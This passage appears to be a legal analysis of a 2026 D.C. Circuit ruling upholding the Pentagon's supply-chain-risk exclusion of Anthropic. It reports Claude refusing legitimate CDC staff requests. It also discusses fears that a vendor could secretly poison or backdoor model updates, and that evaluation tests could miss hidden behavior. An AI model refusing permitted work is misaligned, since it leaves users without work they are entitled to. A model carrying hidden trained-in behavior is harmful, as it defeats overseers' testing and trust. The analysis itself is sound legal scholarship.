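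These protections may be weak in practice. The officials who make the recommendation work for the person who receives it. The majority spoke of "more deference" to the Department on national-security assessments, according to CCIA, and it accepted a complete exclusion without requiring Hegseth to examine each use of Claude. In the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Katsas treated balancing a new technology's risks as the Secretary's job and found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". But if almost any software supplier with limits on its product meets the definition, and judges defer on whether an exclusion is necessary, an agency can fairly easily turn a contract dispute into a security designation. "Virtually unchecked" is an exaggeration, but the concern is sound.

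Henderson said this could force the company that replaces Anthropic to agree to the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". Hegseth's January policy calls for "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, so a replacement would face that choice immediately. It could turn the work down, but a designation would also bar it from subcontracts and brand it a security risk, which could cost it far more than the contract itself.

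A later panel could narrow the ruling by limiting it to the facts of this case. Claude had declined some tasks for government users, and a disagreement over its use in a military operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. A supplier with no such history could argue that its case is different.

The full court could also adopt a reading between the majority's and Henderson's. Under that reading, a supplier would manipulate a product if it deceived the buyer, even without a bad motive, by making the product behave in ways the buyer has not accepted and cannot see. Anthropic's motives would then be irrelevant, as Katsas held, and its openly stated contract terms would not count against it, as Henderson held. The case would depend on how much the Department knew about the limits built into Claude.

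## Whether Claude posed such a risk: the evidence and the alternatives

Even under the majority's broad definition of a supply chain risk, Hegseth could exclude Anthropic only if he also determined in writing that doing so was "necessary to protect national security" and that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available. Anthropic argues that the Department identified no genuine risk and did not reasonably consider milder steps. The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk covered by the law.

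### How judges review the finding

The judges ask whether the Department's record gave a reasonable official enough grounds for the decision, and whether the official who made it explained it rationally. They do not decide for themselves whether Claude is dangerous. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

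Courts defer more to the government on national security, where officials often have to act on predictions and partial information. But the Supreme Court held in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". Deference makes more sense for predictions, such as whether an angry supplier might act against its customer, than for facts an engineer could check, such as whether Anthropic can switch off a model already running on a military network.

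Much of the public evidence on these facts comes from the other lawsuit, in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed the designation under the narrower Section 3252. Its findings do not bind the D.C. Circuit, which had its own record and a looser definition to apply. But the Michael memorandum is central to both cases and the technology is the same, so the California findings are useful for understanding how Claude works, though less useful for judging whether the majority was wrong about Section 4713.

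### Training, safeguards and contract terms

Anthropic can limit what people do with Claude by training the model to refuse some requests, running separate software to monitor for harmful use, or requiring customers to agree not to use Claude for certain things.

Besides training Claude to refuse a list of banned tasks, Anthropic trains it to follow a "constitution", a set of general principles that the company wrote. In a statement that the D.C. Circuit quoted, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said these principles include balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. How a model will apply a principle is harder to predict than whether it will refuse a task on a list.

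The table shows what Anthropic can do with each kind of limit, according to the California court.

| Limit | Before delivery | After delivery | On Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic shapes what the model will refuse | Anthropic cannot change the delivered model, only offer a new one | Yes |
| Real-time safeguards | Anthropic builds the monitoring software | On commercial Claude, the software can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene | Only a monitor that records risk scores; Anthropic cannot see them, and the monitor cannot affect the model |
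| Contract terms | Anthropic negotiates them | Anthropic cannot enforce them by technical means or directly see how the Department uses Claude | Yes, including the two usage restrictions |

These findings rely on declarations by Anthropic's staff, which the government did not rebut in California. According to the declarations, a delivered model cannot degrade or change by itself, and Anthropic cannot read the Department's prompts. Anthropic also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement instead.

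The Department and outside cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. They give the model prompts that mimic real tasks, then compare its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, so its main technical influence over Claude Gov is the training it does before delivering each version.

### The Michael memorandum

The Department's reasons come largely from Michael's 2 March memorandum. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He described the model as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

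Michael then said that Anthropic's conduct had turned a manageable business negotiation into an "unacceptable national security threat". He said the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, and become "increasingly hostile" in the press while private talks continued. He also said its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations.

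The California court found little evidence for these claims. The administrative record contained no explanation of how Anthropic could technically reach a deployed model, or why the Department's own tests would miss drift or hidden biases. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond the two usage restrictions. Michael later explained that by such a role he meant the calls for exceptions discussed in December 2025. The record included a vendor's background report on Anthropic, dated 26 February, but the court found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

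The memorandum's timing and authorship also weaken it. Hegseth publicly ordered the designation on Friday, 27 February, and Michael, the Department's negotiator in the contract dispute, wrote his assessment on the next business day, 2 March. Before that day, the Department had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic, despite its long vetting of the company. The assessment may still be correct, but judges have less reason to defer to it as expert judgment.

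In its April order, the panel described a refusal by Anthropic as the "impetus" for the determination, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). A contract dispute can reveal a risk that nobody had noticed, but the Department still needed evidence that Anthropic might act on its objections through the model itself, and it pointed to two incidents.

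### The refusals at the CDC

In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The government repeatedly cited the incident in its California briefs. The D.C. Circuit majority likewise relied on the fact that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".

Anthropic answers that the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov. It says it worked promptly with the government and outside partners to fix the problem once it learned of it. The California court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution. Anthropic also says that, apart from the negotiations over the usage restrictions, it received only positive feedback from government customers on Claude's performance.

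The incident shows that Claude's built-in limits can obstruct legitimate government work, and a soldier would have much less time than a health official to wait for a fix. But the incident is weak evidence about the models the military was using, because Anthropic built Claude Gov partly to avoid such refusals. It is even weaker evidence of sabotage, since the CDC could see that the model had refused and Anthropic helped remove the obstacle.

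### The question about the Venezuela operation

The other incident concerned Claude's use in the US military operation in Venezuela on 3 January 2026. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned whether that use was proper when speaking to a company that supplies the Department with software for operations.

Anthropic says it did not object. Amodei told the Department so before the exclusion, which the government did not dispute in California. He wrote publicly on 26 February that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". The California court noted that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

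The D.C. Circuit majority gave the episode much more weight. It said that "a dispute arose" over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation, and that this left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Michael's memorandum fits awkwardly with this account, because he described the use as "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. If so, the Department doubted whether Anthropic would abide by the contract, not what the contract allowed.

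Such a doubt is understandable, since commanders would not want a supplier asking questions about a mission, and the Department could reasonably prefer one that did not. But asking a business partner a question is very different from interfering with a model, and Anthropic had no technical means of stopping the use. The episode would matter more if Anthropic had afterwards trained a new version to refuse similar tasks, but the Department does not appear to have offered evidence that it did.

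### From deployed models to new versions

The government's explanation of the danger changed soon after Anthropic sued. In his declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. A week later he filed another declaration that omitted this claim and discussed only the risk from updates.

By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling the California court that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They warned instead of "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly train unwanted behavior into a future version. The court treated this as a concession that the fear of interference during an operation was unfounded. It also took the change as evidence that the official reasons were a pretext.

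Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit in its opening brief that it has no access to Claude after the Department deploys it and no switch to turn it off, according to *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026). The panel had asked about this in its April order, but also about whether Anthropic could affect its models before delivery or through updates.

The majority answered Anthropic by pointing to updates. It reasoned that the Department cannot be expected to use systems "trapped in amber". A version that was safe in March will soon be out of date, and Anthropic decides how to train the next one. This is a good reply to the argument about the kill switch, because a military that wants every new version quickly, as Hegseth's January strategy requires, has to rely on the company that trains it.

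Anthropic objects that every AI supplier trains its models, so if the power to train the next version is a supply chain risk, OpenAI, Google and every other developer present the same risk. In California, according to the court, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left its distrust of Anthropic as the only difference it could cite.

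The objection shows that control over training cannot by itself justify excluding one company, but not that the Department must treat all suppliers alike. A bank may take the keys away from an employee it has good reason to suspect, even though many other employees could also steal from it. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the vendor were together enough to justify the exclusion, Bloomberg reported. Whether they were right depends on the government's reasons for that distrust.

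Those reasons are weak if the feared harm is secret sabotage. Anthropic stated its objections openly, offered to help the Department move to another supplier, and, as far as the public record shows, never tampered with a model. The government told the California court that it was auditing Anthropic's technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but did not claim to have found any. The fear of sabotage is also hard to reconcile with the February ultimatum. Hegseth had said that Anthropic would avoid designation if it accepted "all lawful uses" on 27 February. But the government argued in a later filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, in which case accepting those terms would not have removed the risk.

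Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of "manipulate", it was enough that Anthropic openly trains limits into Claude, that those limits had already blocked some government requests, and that the company might disagree with the Department about what Claude should do. Anthropic admits the first point, and the CDC incident supports the second. Because the majority did not need to find a risk of secret sabotage, most of the California court's findings do not undermine its conclusion. But a risk of open refusals is less serious than a risk of sabotage, and the Department should have more ways to deal with it.

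### What else the Department could have done

There is almost no public evidence that the Department considered alternatives. The California court found "boilerplate" statements from Hegseth that no less intrusive measure was available, but no discussion of any particular measure. Michael later declared that the Department had considered less restrictive steps, but did not say which. In the D.C. case, Anthropic argued that the Secretary had failed to consider narrower procurement actions and operational controls. It relied on *City of Brookings v. FCC* (1987), in which the D.C. Circuit held that an agency must consider responsible alternatives and explain why it rejects them.

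The most obvious alternative was for the Pentagon to end the relationship through the ordinary procurement tools that Anthropic listed in its brief. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, contrasted using the 2018 law with winding down the relationship through normal procurement channels, and reported that a less intrusive way to end it came up at oral argument.

The government replied in California that cancelling its own contract would not stop other contractors from using Claude in military work. This point is serious because the Department obtained Claude largely through companies such as Palantir. The California court answered that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies that the government has suspended or debarred (formally barred from federal contracts).

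The court's second answer is less convincing than its first. The rule it cited applies to subcontracts above $45,000 but exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, a category that might include ordinary Claude. The government would also have to suspend or debar Anthropic first, itself a serious measure. But the Department could have written a ban on Claude into individual contracts, or negotiated with the few large contractors that mattered most.

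Testing was another option, and the Department was already doing it. The California court stressed that the Department decides when to deploy a new version, so it could have kept an approved model in service until it was satisfied with the next one. The court also found that the government had offered no evidence that the existing tests were inadequate. But evaluators can try only a sample of the possible requests, so they could miss a behavior that appears only in rare circumstances, particularly if someone had hidden it on purpose. They are much more likely to catch ordinary refusals, because they can test the model on the tasks that soldiers and analysts will give it.

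The "trapped in amber" argument is weaker against this option than against the claim about a kill switch. The Department could have delayed an update until it finished testing, without having to accept every new version immediately or keep an old one forever. Slower updates might put it behind an opponent that adopts new models faster, but the Department would have to explain why that risk made testing an unreasonable alternative.

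Hegseth excluded all of Anthropic's products and services, but a narrower exclusion was also possible. Section 4713 requires the agency head to specify the class of procurement actions that a determination covers, so Congress evidently expected agencies to choose among them. Hegseth could, for example, have excluded Claude from weapons systems and the command of forces while allowing contractors to use it to write routine software or summarize documents.

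The majority defended this as a "clean break", and there are practical reasons to want one. Contractors build Claude into other products, so a partial ban would require the Department to track who was using which version and for what. Software that a contractor writes with Claude's help could also end up in a sensitive system. And if the Department really suspected sabotage, it would have little reason to leave Anthropic any access.

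But a less tidy measure can still be reasonably available. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have generally judged an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave, not by better ones that lawyers or judges think of later. The full court could accept that a clean break was sensible and still ask where the Department's March papers compared it with a partial ban. This is the weakest part of the Department's case, because the law requires a finding on alternatives as well as one on risk.

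### The threat to compel supply, and the continued talks

Anthropic also argues that the Department did not behave as if it feared the company. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic or to compel it to supply the Department under the Defense Production Act. By Anthropic's account, he said nothing at the meeting about Claude being unsafe, insecure or open to compromise, and the government did not dispute this in California. The California court, like Amodei, found the two threats inconsistent.

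The contradiction is slightly less plain than this suggests, because a product can be both essential and risky, and the more the military depends on it, the more harm an unreliable supplier can do. A legal order to supply Claude without restrictions could have been a sensible remedy if the Department was worried about limits that Anthropic openly placed on the model. But forcing Anthropic to build a model would have been reckless if the Department believed the company might secretly poison it. The threat therefore undermines the fear of sabotage in Michael's memorandum much more than it undermines the majority's narrower account of the risk.

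Hegseth's six-month transition period raises a similar problem. In its first motion to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic pointed out that the Department was still requiring its services while barring contractors from using them. The Department could reasonably justify the delay by saying that removing Claude immediately would have disrupted operations, but continuing to use Claude implies that it thought the versions it had already tested were safe enough for that period.

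Michael also kept negotiating. On 4 March, two days after describing an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close here". The California court found this "wholly inconsistent" with his assessment, and took a similar view of the government's later interest in Anthropic's Mythos model. The email was not in the administrative record in California, but the court admitted it as evidence of pretext.

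A negotiator may keep talking to a company he distrusts. The right terms might have reduced the Department's uncertainty about what Claude would do, because they could have settled which uses were allowed and perhaps which limits Anthropic would leave out of future versions. But a contract would have done little to protect the Department from a company willing to secretly sabotage its own product.

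## Notice and the chance to respond

Hegseth excluded Anthropic before the company had seen the Michael memorandum or been able to answer it. Anthropic claims that the Department violated both the notice rule in Section 4713 and the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to deprive anyone of liberty or property "without due process of law". A court could accept one claim and reject the other, because Congress can require more procedure than the Constitution does, and a statutory exception does not release the government from a constitutional duty.

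### The notice rule and its exception

Section 4713 normally requires the agency to notify the supplier and give it a chance to respond before the agency head makes the determination that allows an exclusion. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes an exception for emergencies. An agency head may "temporarily delay" the notice if he determines that "an urgent national security interest" requires him to act immediately. He must still notify the supplier and let it respond "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the emergency.

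Hegseth relied on the exception, so Anthropic's chance to respond came after the decision:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth publicly directs the Department to designate Anthropic |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the determination |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the notice by email |
| 19 March | The Department sends a supplemental notice with its supporting materials |
| After 19 March | Anthropic responds |
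| 3 June | Hegseth denies reconsideration |

The Department described the decision as already made. In its notice of 4 March, which Anthropic quoted in its petition for review, the Department wrote that it had "determined" that the company's products presented a supply chain risk. Anthropic had to sue without seeing the memorandum.

In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic complains that Hegseth invoked urgency in "a single conclusory sentence", according to Bot Mutiny. One sentence might be enough if the emergency were obvious. When the panel refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it stressed that the Department was securing AI technology "during an active military conflict", according to the D.C. Circuit docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The conflict explains why the Department needed software it could rely on, but does not by itself explain why it could not wait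 for Anthropic's answer.

The dates do not suggest urgency. Michael had finished his four-page memorandum by 2 March, so the Department could have attached it to the email of 4 March, but Anthropic did not receive it until 19 March, the court's deadline for the government to respond to Anthropic's request to suspend the exclusion. The Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. If it had started the ordinary procedure on 24 February, when Hegseth threatened the designation in person, the usual 30 days for a response would have ended on 26 March.

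The government could reply that contractors might have built Claude into more military systems during those 30 days. That would have been a drawback, but a small one compared with the Department's own six months of continued use.

### The June decision

The court learned late that Hegseth had refused to reconsider. Two days after the May argument, the panel ordered extra briefs on its own initiative, due on 28 May. Both sides asked for another week, and the panel moved the deadline to 4 June. Hegseth denied reconsideration on 3 June, and Anthropic told the court by letter on the evening of 4 June, a few hours after both sides had filed their briefs.

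After Anthropic filed its protective petition, the panel allowed another round of briefs, which ran from 6 July to 3 August. Henderson would have denied the request for more briefs, according to the docket entry, which gives no reason. Anthropic argued that the June decision did not cure the defects in the original designation, according to MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process*.

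The majority disagreed, and the June decision became the basis of its ruling on the statutory claim.

### Why the majority found any error harmless

Under the harmless-error rule, the party complaining of a procedural mistake normally has to show that the mistake harmed it, as the Supreme Court held in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009).

The majority held that Anthropic could not show that the lack of an earlier hearing had harmed it, because Anthropic had, in the passage Bot Mutiny quotes, "already mounted a failed challenge." The Department had sent its materials, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused to change his mind. In effect, the majority treated the refusal in June as proof of how Hegseth would have answered in March. It could therefore reject the statutory claim without deciding whether the emergency was real.

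This makes some practical sense. The usual remedy for a missing hearing is to hold one, and Anthropic had arguably already had one. If the court had sent the case back, Hegseth would probably have read much the same response and refused again.

A change in the Department's evidence also helps the majority. In late March Michael dropped his claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, but Hegseth still reaffirmed the exclusion in June. The correction Anthropic most wanted to make does not seem to have changed the result.

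But by June, Hegseth had announced the designation publicly, and the Department had cancelled Anthropic's agreement and ordered its products removed. Government lawyers were defending the decision in two courts, where a reversal would have looked like an admission. Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth himself rejected Anthropic's request, so no new decision-maker considered it. His refusal is therefore weak evidence of what an official who had not yet committed himself would have done.

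In *New Jersey v. EPA* (1980), the D.C. Circuit held that letting people comment after a regulation takes effect is no substitute for hearing them beforehand, partly because officials are more open to alternatives early on.

The Supreme Court has been less receptive. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), it refused to ask whether officials had kept an open mind about comments they received after issuing interim rules. The majority could use that decision to answer the complaint about Hegseth's commitment. But that case concerned rules for the general public, and a decision about one named company depends much more on facts that the company is best placed to correct.

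Another difficulty for Anthropic is that Hegseth may have made up his mind before March. He issued his ultimatum on 24 February and announced the result three days later. A hearing held between his post and his signature would probably have been as futile as the one in June. Anthropic has a better case if the comparison is with the procedure Congress prescribed, under which the Department would have given its reasons and read Anthropic's answer before Hegseth announced anything.

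The majority's reasoning could also leave the notice rule with little force. An agency could exclude a supplier without notice, hear its objections later and reject them, and the rejection would count as proof that the lack of notice did no harm. The supplier could prove otherwise only by persuading the agency to reverse itself, and then it would have little reason to sue. The full court could avoid this without ruling that a late hearing never counts. It could require the agency to show that it seriously considered the supplier's response, for example by answering the supplier's main evidence.

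Even a serious reconsideration in June would not have undone the three months Anthropic had spent under the exclusion. The majority asked whether the outcome would have been different, which leaves out the harm of being excluded without a hearing during those months, and the due process claim is largely about that harm.

### What due process protects

Nobody has a constitutional right to a government contract, and Anthropic does not claim one, so it has to show that the government took away some other liberty or property. Companies usually do this with the "stigma-plus" doctrine, under which damage to a company's reputation counts as such a loss if the government also changes the company's legal position.

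The doctrine goes back to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief posted notices in liquor stores forbidding the sale of alcohol to a named woman. The notices disgraced her and took away a right that everyone else had. The Supreme Court held that she was entitled to notice and a hearing first.

The D.C. Circuit applied the doctrine to a Pentagon list five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel in favor of a Chinese company that makes laser sensors for cars. The Secretary of Defense had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for the Department's contracts. The label damaged Hesai's reputation, and the ineligibility changed its legal position. Hesai did not have to name a particular contract it had lost, because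 the relevant loss was the right to be considered along with everyone else.

Anthropic's position is very similar. The Department publicly called it a security risk and barred it from contracts and subcontracts. TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade associations argued in an amicus brief that this effectively debarred the company without the required process. The majority appears to have rejected Anthropic's claim because it considered the process adequate, not because it thought the company had no interest to protect.

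### A hearing before or after

Under the Supreme Court's general test, from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is without more procedure, and how much the extra procedure would burden the government. The hearing normally has to come before the loss, because a later hearing can at best repair a mistake that an earlier one could have prevented.

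Courts allow the government to act first and hold a hearing later if waiting would defeat the purpose of acting. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without warning because the owner could have used the time to sail it away, hide it or destroy it. Ordinary procurement rules also let an agency suspend a contractor immediately and hear its response afterwards, but a suspension is meant to be temporary.

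The Anthropic majority held that the need to move quickly justified a later hearing here too. In its view, the Department "promptly notified" Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company "a fair opportunity to contest" them. Fifteen days passed between the first notice and the supporting materials, and another 76 passed before Hegseth answered.

Urgency therefore matters much more to the due process ruling than to the statutory one. The majority could assume that Hegseth had misused the emergency exception and still call the mistake harmless. But it needed a real reason for haste to explain why the Constitution allowed him to act before Anthropic could respond, so Anthropic's complaint about the single sentence weakens this part of the ruling more.

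### The precedents on national-security designations

Anthropic says that D.C. Circuit precedent let the Department postpone the hearing only if it showed a "particularized need". Bot Mutiny's account of the petition does not name the cases, but the phrase comes from *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), and Anthropic's comparison with "purported foreign terrorist organizations" also fits that decision. Garcia described that decision in *Hesai*, along with two later ones that followed it.

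In *National Council*, the Secretary of State designated two groups together as a foreign terrorist organization. The court held that she should first have told them of the planned designation, shown them the unclassified evidence and let them respond at least in writing. The government could withhold secrets for national security, but national security alone did not justify delaying all of these steps until after the designation.

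The second case, *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State* (2010), concerned a group that had asked the State Department to lift its designation. The court held that letting the group submit its own evidence was not enough, because the group could not see and rebut the unclassified material against it until the decision was final.

*Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) extended the rule to business. A company with Chinese owners had bought four American wind-farm companies, and the President ordered it, on national-security grounds, to give them up. Henderson wrote the court's opinion, which held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it.

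The government can distinguish all three cases to some extent. A terrorist designation has much harsher consequences than losing a customer, and Ralls already owned the property it had to give up. By June 2026, Anthropic had received the unclassified reasons, a chance to answer them and a decision on its answer. None of the challengers in the three cases had received all of this. The petition's comparison is therefore fair about when the hearing should happen, but understates how much process Anthropic eventually received.

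*Hesai* is harder to distinguish. As in Anthropic's case, the Department had labelled a company and cut it off from contracts, and argued that national security justified acting first. It feared that companies warned in advance would hide their ties to foreign governments. The court rejected this argument because the Department had not explained it specifically, and noted that Hesai had been on the list before and so already knew of the Department's interest. Anthropic also knew what was coming, because Hegseth had told its executives on 24 February, so a fear of tipping off a hostile supplier can hardly justify the delay.

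The *Hesai* court also rejected the Department's argument that any error was harmless because the company had never identified new evidence that might have changed the result. Garcia cited *National Council*, in which the court had no reason to think that the groups could have changed the Secretary's mind, but refused to assume that they could not. Quoting an earlier case, he added that an "utter failure" to follow required procedures is not harmless if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect.

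The Anthropic majority can say that it did not have to guess, because Hegseth had considered the company's response and refused. In *Hesai*, by contrast, the Department had listed the company again in June 2026, this time with published reasons, but the court suspected that it might have skipped the advance hearing again. This difference between the cases makes the conflict over harmless error less clear than Anthropic suggests. The difference would matter less if Hegseth's June decision relied on reasons that Anthropic had not seen in March. In *Hesai*, the company's knowledge of an earlier listing did not cure the problem, partly because the Department had added new grounds and evidence.

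The conflict over urgency is sharper. Under *National Council* and *Hesai*, the Department has to explain specifically why advance notice would have harmed national security. If Anthropic is right that Hegseth offered only one conclusory sentence, he does not seem to have done so. The majority might cite the war and Claude's place in classified systems, but neither shows what would have gone wrong during a 30-day wait.

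The panel probably knew about *Hesai* before it ruled. On 19 August, the day after *Hesai* was decided, Anthropic sent the judges a letter about new authority and attached a decision. The docket entry does not name the decision, but the timing suggests it was *Hesai*. The government replied a week later in 295 words.

### The California court and Judge Henderson

The California court reached the opposite conclusion on urgency. In its preliminary injunction of 26 March, the Northern District of California (2026) found that Anthropic "had no notice or opportunity to respond" and that this probably violated due process. Its final ruling in August went further, holding that Anthropic had a protected liberty interest, that there was a serious risk of a mistaken decision, and that the government had not shown "any urgency" that justified skipping a hearing beforehand.

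The California court also found that the Department had conceded procedural errors under Section 3252 and that the errors were not harmless. That finding has limited value in the D.C. Circuit because Section 3252 has its own required steps. The California case also covered broader measures than the one the D.C. Circuit is reviewing.

The constitutional disagreement is harder to explain by differences between the two laws. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under Section 3252's narrower definition of risk. But whether the Department had time to hear Anthropic first does not depend on how either law defines a supply chain risk, and both courts were reviewing the same official's actions in the same week.

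Accounts of Henderson's dissent describe only her reading of "supply chain risk", not any view on notice or due process. She did not need to reach either question, because on her reading the law did not allow the exclusion however much notice the Department gave. Her opinion in *Ralls* suggests some sympathy for Anthropic's argument, but in that case the government had not offered a later hearing.

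### What Anthropic would gain by winning

Winning on due process alone might not end Anthropic's exclusion. In *National Council*, *People's Mojahedin* and *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit found a violation but left the designation in force while the government supplied the missing process. If the full court did the same here, Anthropic would remain excluded while Hegseth considered its objections again, and he could reach the same result.

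The statutory claim could help Anthropic more, because 41 U.S.C. § 1327 requires the court to set aside an exclusion if the agency skipped a required procedure. But courts have sometimes left decisions in place under similar wording in the Administrative Procedure Act, especially when the agency could easily fix the mistake. To be sure of getting the exclusion lifted, Anthropic probably needs to prove an error that another hearing could not fix.

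## Whether the exclusion was retaliation for speech

If the Department excluded Anthropic to punish its speech, another hearing could not fix the decision. The Department would have to decide again and justify any exclusion on other grounds. Anthropic alleged retaliation in its first filings, and the Department rejected the claim in its May brief to the D.C. Circuit (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ*).

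Two courts have reached opposite conclusions on the claim. Katsas and Rao found no connection between Anthropic's speech and the Section 4713 exclusion. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the company's speech was a substantial motive for the parallel designation. Henderson did not reach the question, because she concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

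### How courts test for retaliation

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing protected speech, even with a measure they could lawfully take for another reason. For example, a city may stop hiring a towing company because its trucks are always late, but not because its owner criticized the mayor.

In the passage that Reason reproduced, the D.C. Circuit majority listed three things a challenger must prove:

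- It engaged in protected speech.
- The government took "materially adverse action" against it.
- The speech caused that action.

Lin applied a slightly different version of the test from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It requires that the government's action would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again, and that the speech was "a substantial motivating factor" in that action.

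Officials often have more than one motive, a problem the Supreme Court addressed in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). A school board had declined to rehire a teacher who had told a radio station about a memo on teacher dress and had also made obscene gestures at students. The Court held that the teacher first had to show that his speech was a motivating factor. The board could then defend itself by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Lin took this shift in the burden of proof from a later case, *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), and stressed that the government must show that it would have acted without the speech, not merely that it could have.

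Both courts readily accepted that the exclusion harmed Anthropic. The majority wrote that it "plainly qualifies" as adverse action, and the government did not dispute the point in California.

Several outside groups supported Anthropic on free speech. The Cato Institute and four other groups backed the retaliation claim in both courts. Their joint filing in California was the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work on AI told her that the government's measures would chill "professional debate" about the technology's risks. These briefs help explain why the case matters beyond Anthropic, but a chilling effect does not prove that Hegseth acted because of anything the company said.

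### Advocacy, criticism and the refusal to sign

Both sides tend to treat three of Anthropic's actions as one. Anthropic has campaigned for AI safety since its founding, through research, essays and interviews. In early 2026 it publicly criticized the Department's demand for "all lawful uses". It also refused to sign a contract containing that term.

The campaigning is plainly speech, and the majority held that the First Amendment "squarely protects" it. The public criticism is also speech, though the government argued in California that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue" because everything Anthropic said was connected to a contract negotiation.

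Lin rejected that argument, citing two Supreme Court cases. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Court treated a union's bargaining with a state as speech on matters of great public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a New York regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to cut ties with the gun-rights group, and the Court refused to treat the dispute as only about business relationships. Lin concluded that Anthropic's statements to the Department about its red lines and the reasons for them were protected speech, whether made privately or publicly.

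The refusal itself is harder to classify as speech, because declining to sell on a buyer's terms is ordinarily commercial conduct, however principled the seller's reasons. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) calls Anthropic's position noble but concludes that "the refusal itself is not speech". *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) supports this view. Law schools had restricted military recruiters' access to their campuses in protest at a Pentagon policy, and the Supreme Court held that the restriction was not inherently expressive, because an observer could recognize the protest only if the schools explained it. Anthropic's refusal also needed explaining. The company's brief cites *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the flag-burning case, apparently to argue that the refusal was expressive conduct, but burning a flag at a protest conveys a message much more directly than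 refusing a contract's terms.

Dorf on Law allows one exception, based on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create custom wedding sites that contradicted her beliefs. Anthropic could arguably object on similar grounds to building a custom Claude, because developers build language models partly out of expression. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) develops this idea from Claude's "constitution" and cites tests in which one Claude model violated that document only 2% of the time under sustained pressure.

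The argument does not fit the exclusion very well. The "all lawful uses" term would have removed two contractual restrictions, but its wording did not require Anthropic to write or train anything new. The argument would be stronger if the Department had used the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic build a model without the company's principles.

Anthropic has not clearly separated its speech from its refusal to remove safety limits. In its opening brief, Anthropic says Hegseth acted because of its "public statements and positions in contract negotiations". In its emergency motion in March, it described the exclusion as retaliation for the refusal, according to the case summary accompanying the D.C. Circuit docket. If the refusal alone provoked Hegseth, and a refusal is not speech, the First Amendment claim fails no matter how excessive his response was.

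### The majority's timeline

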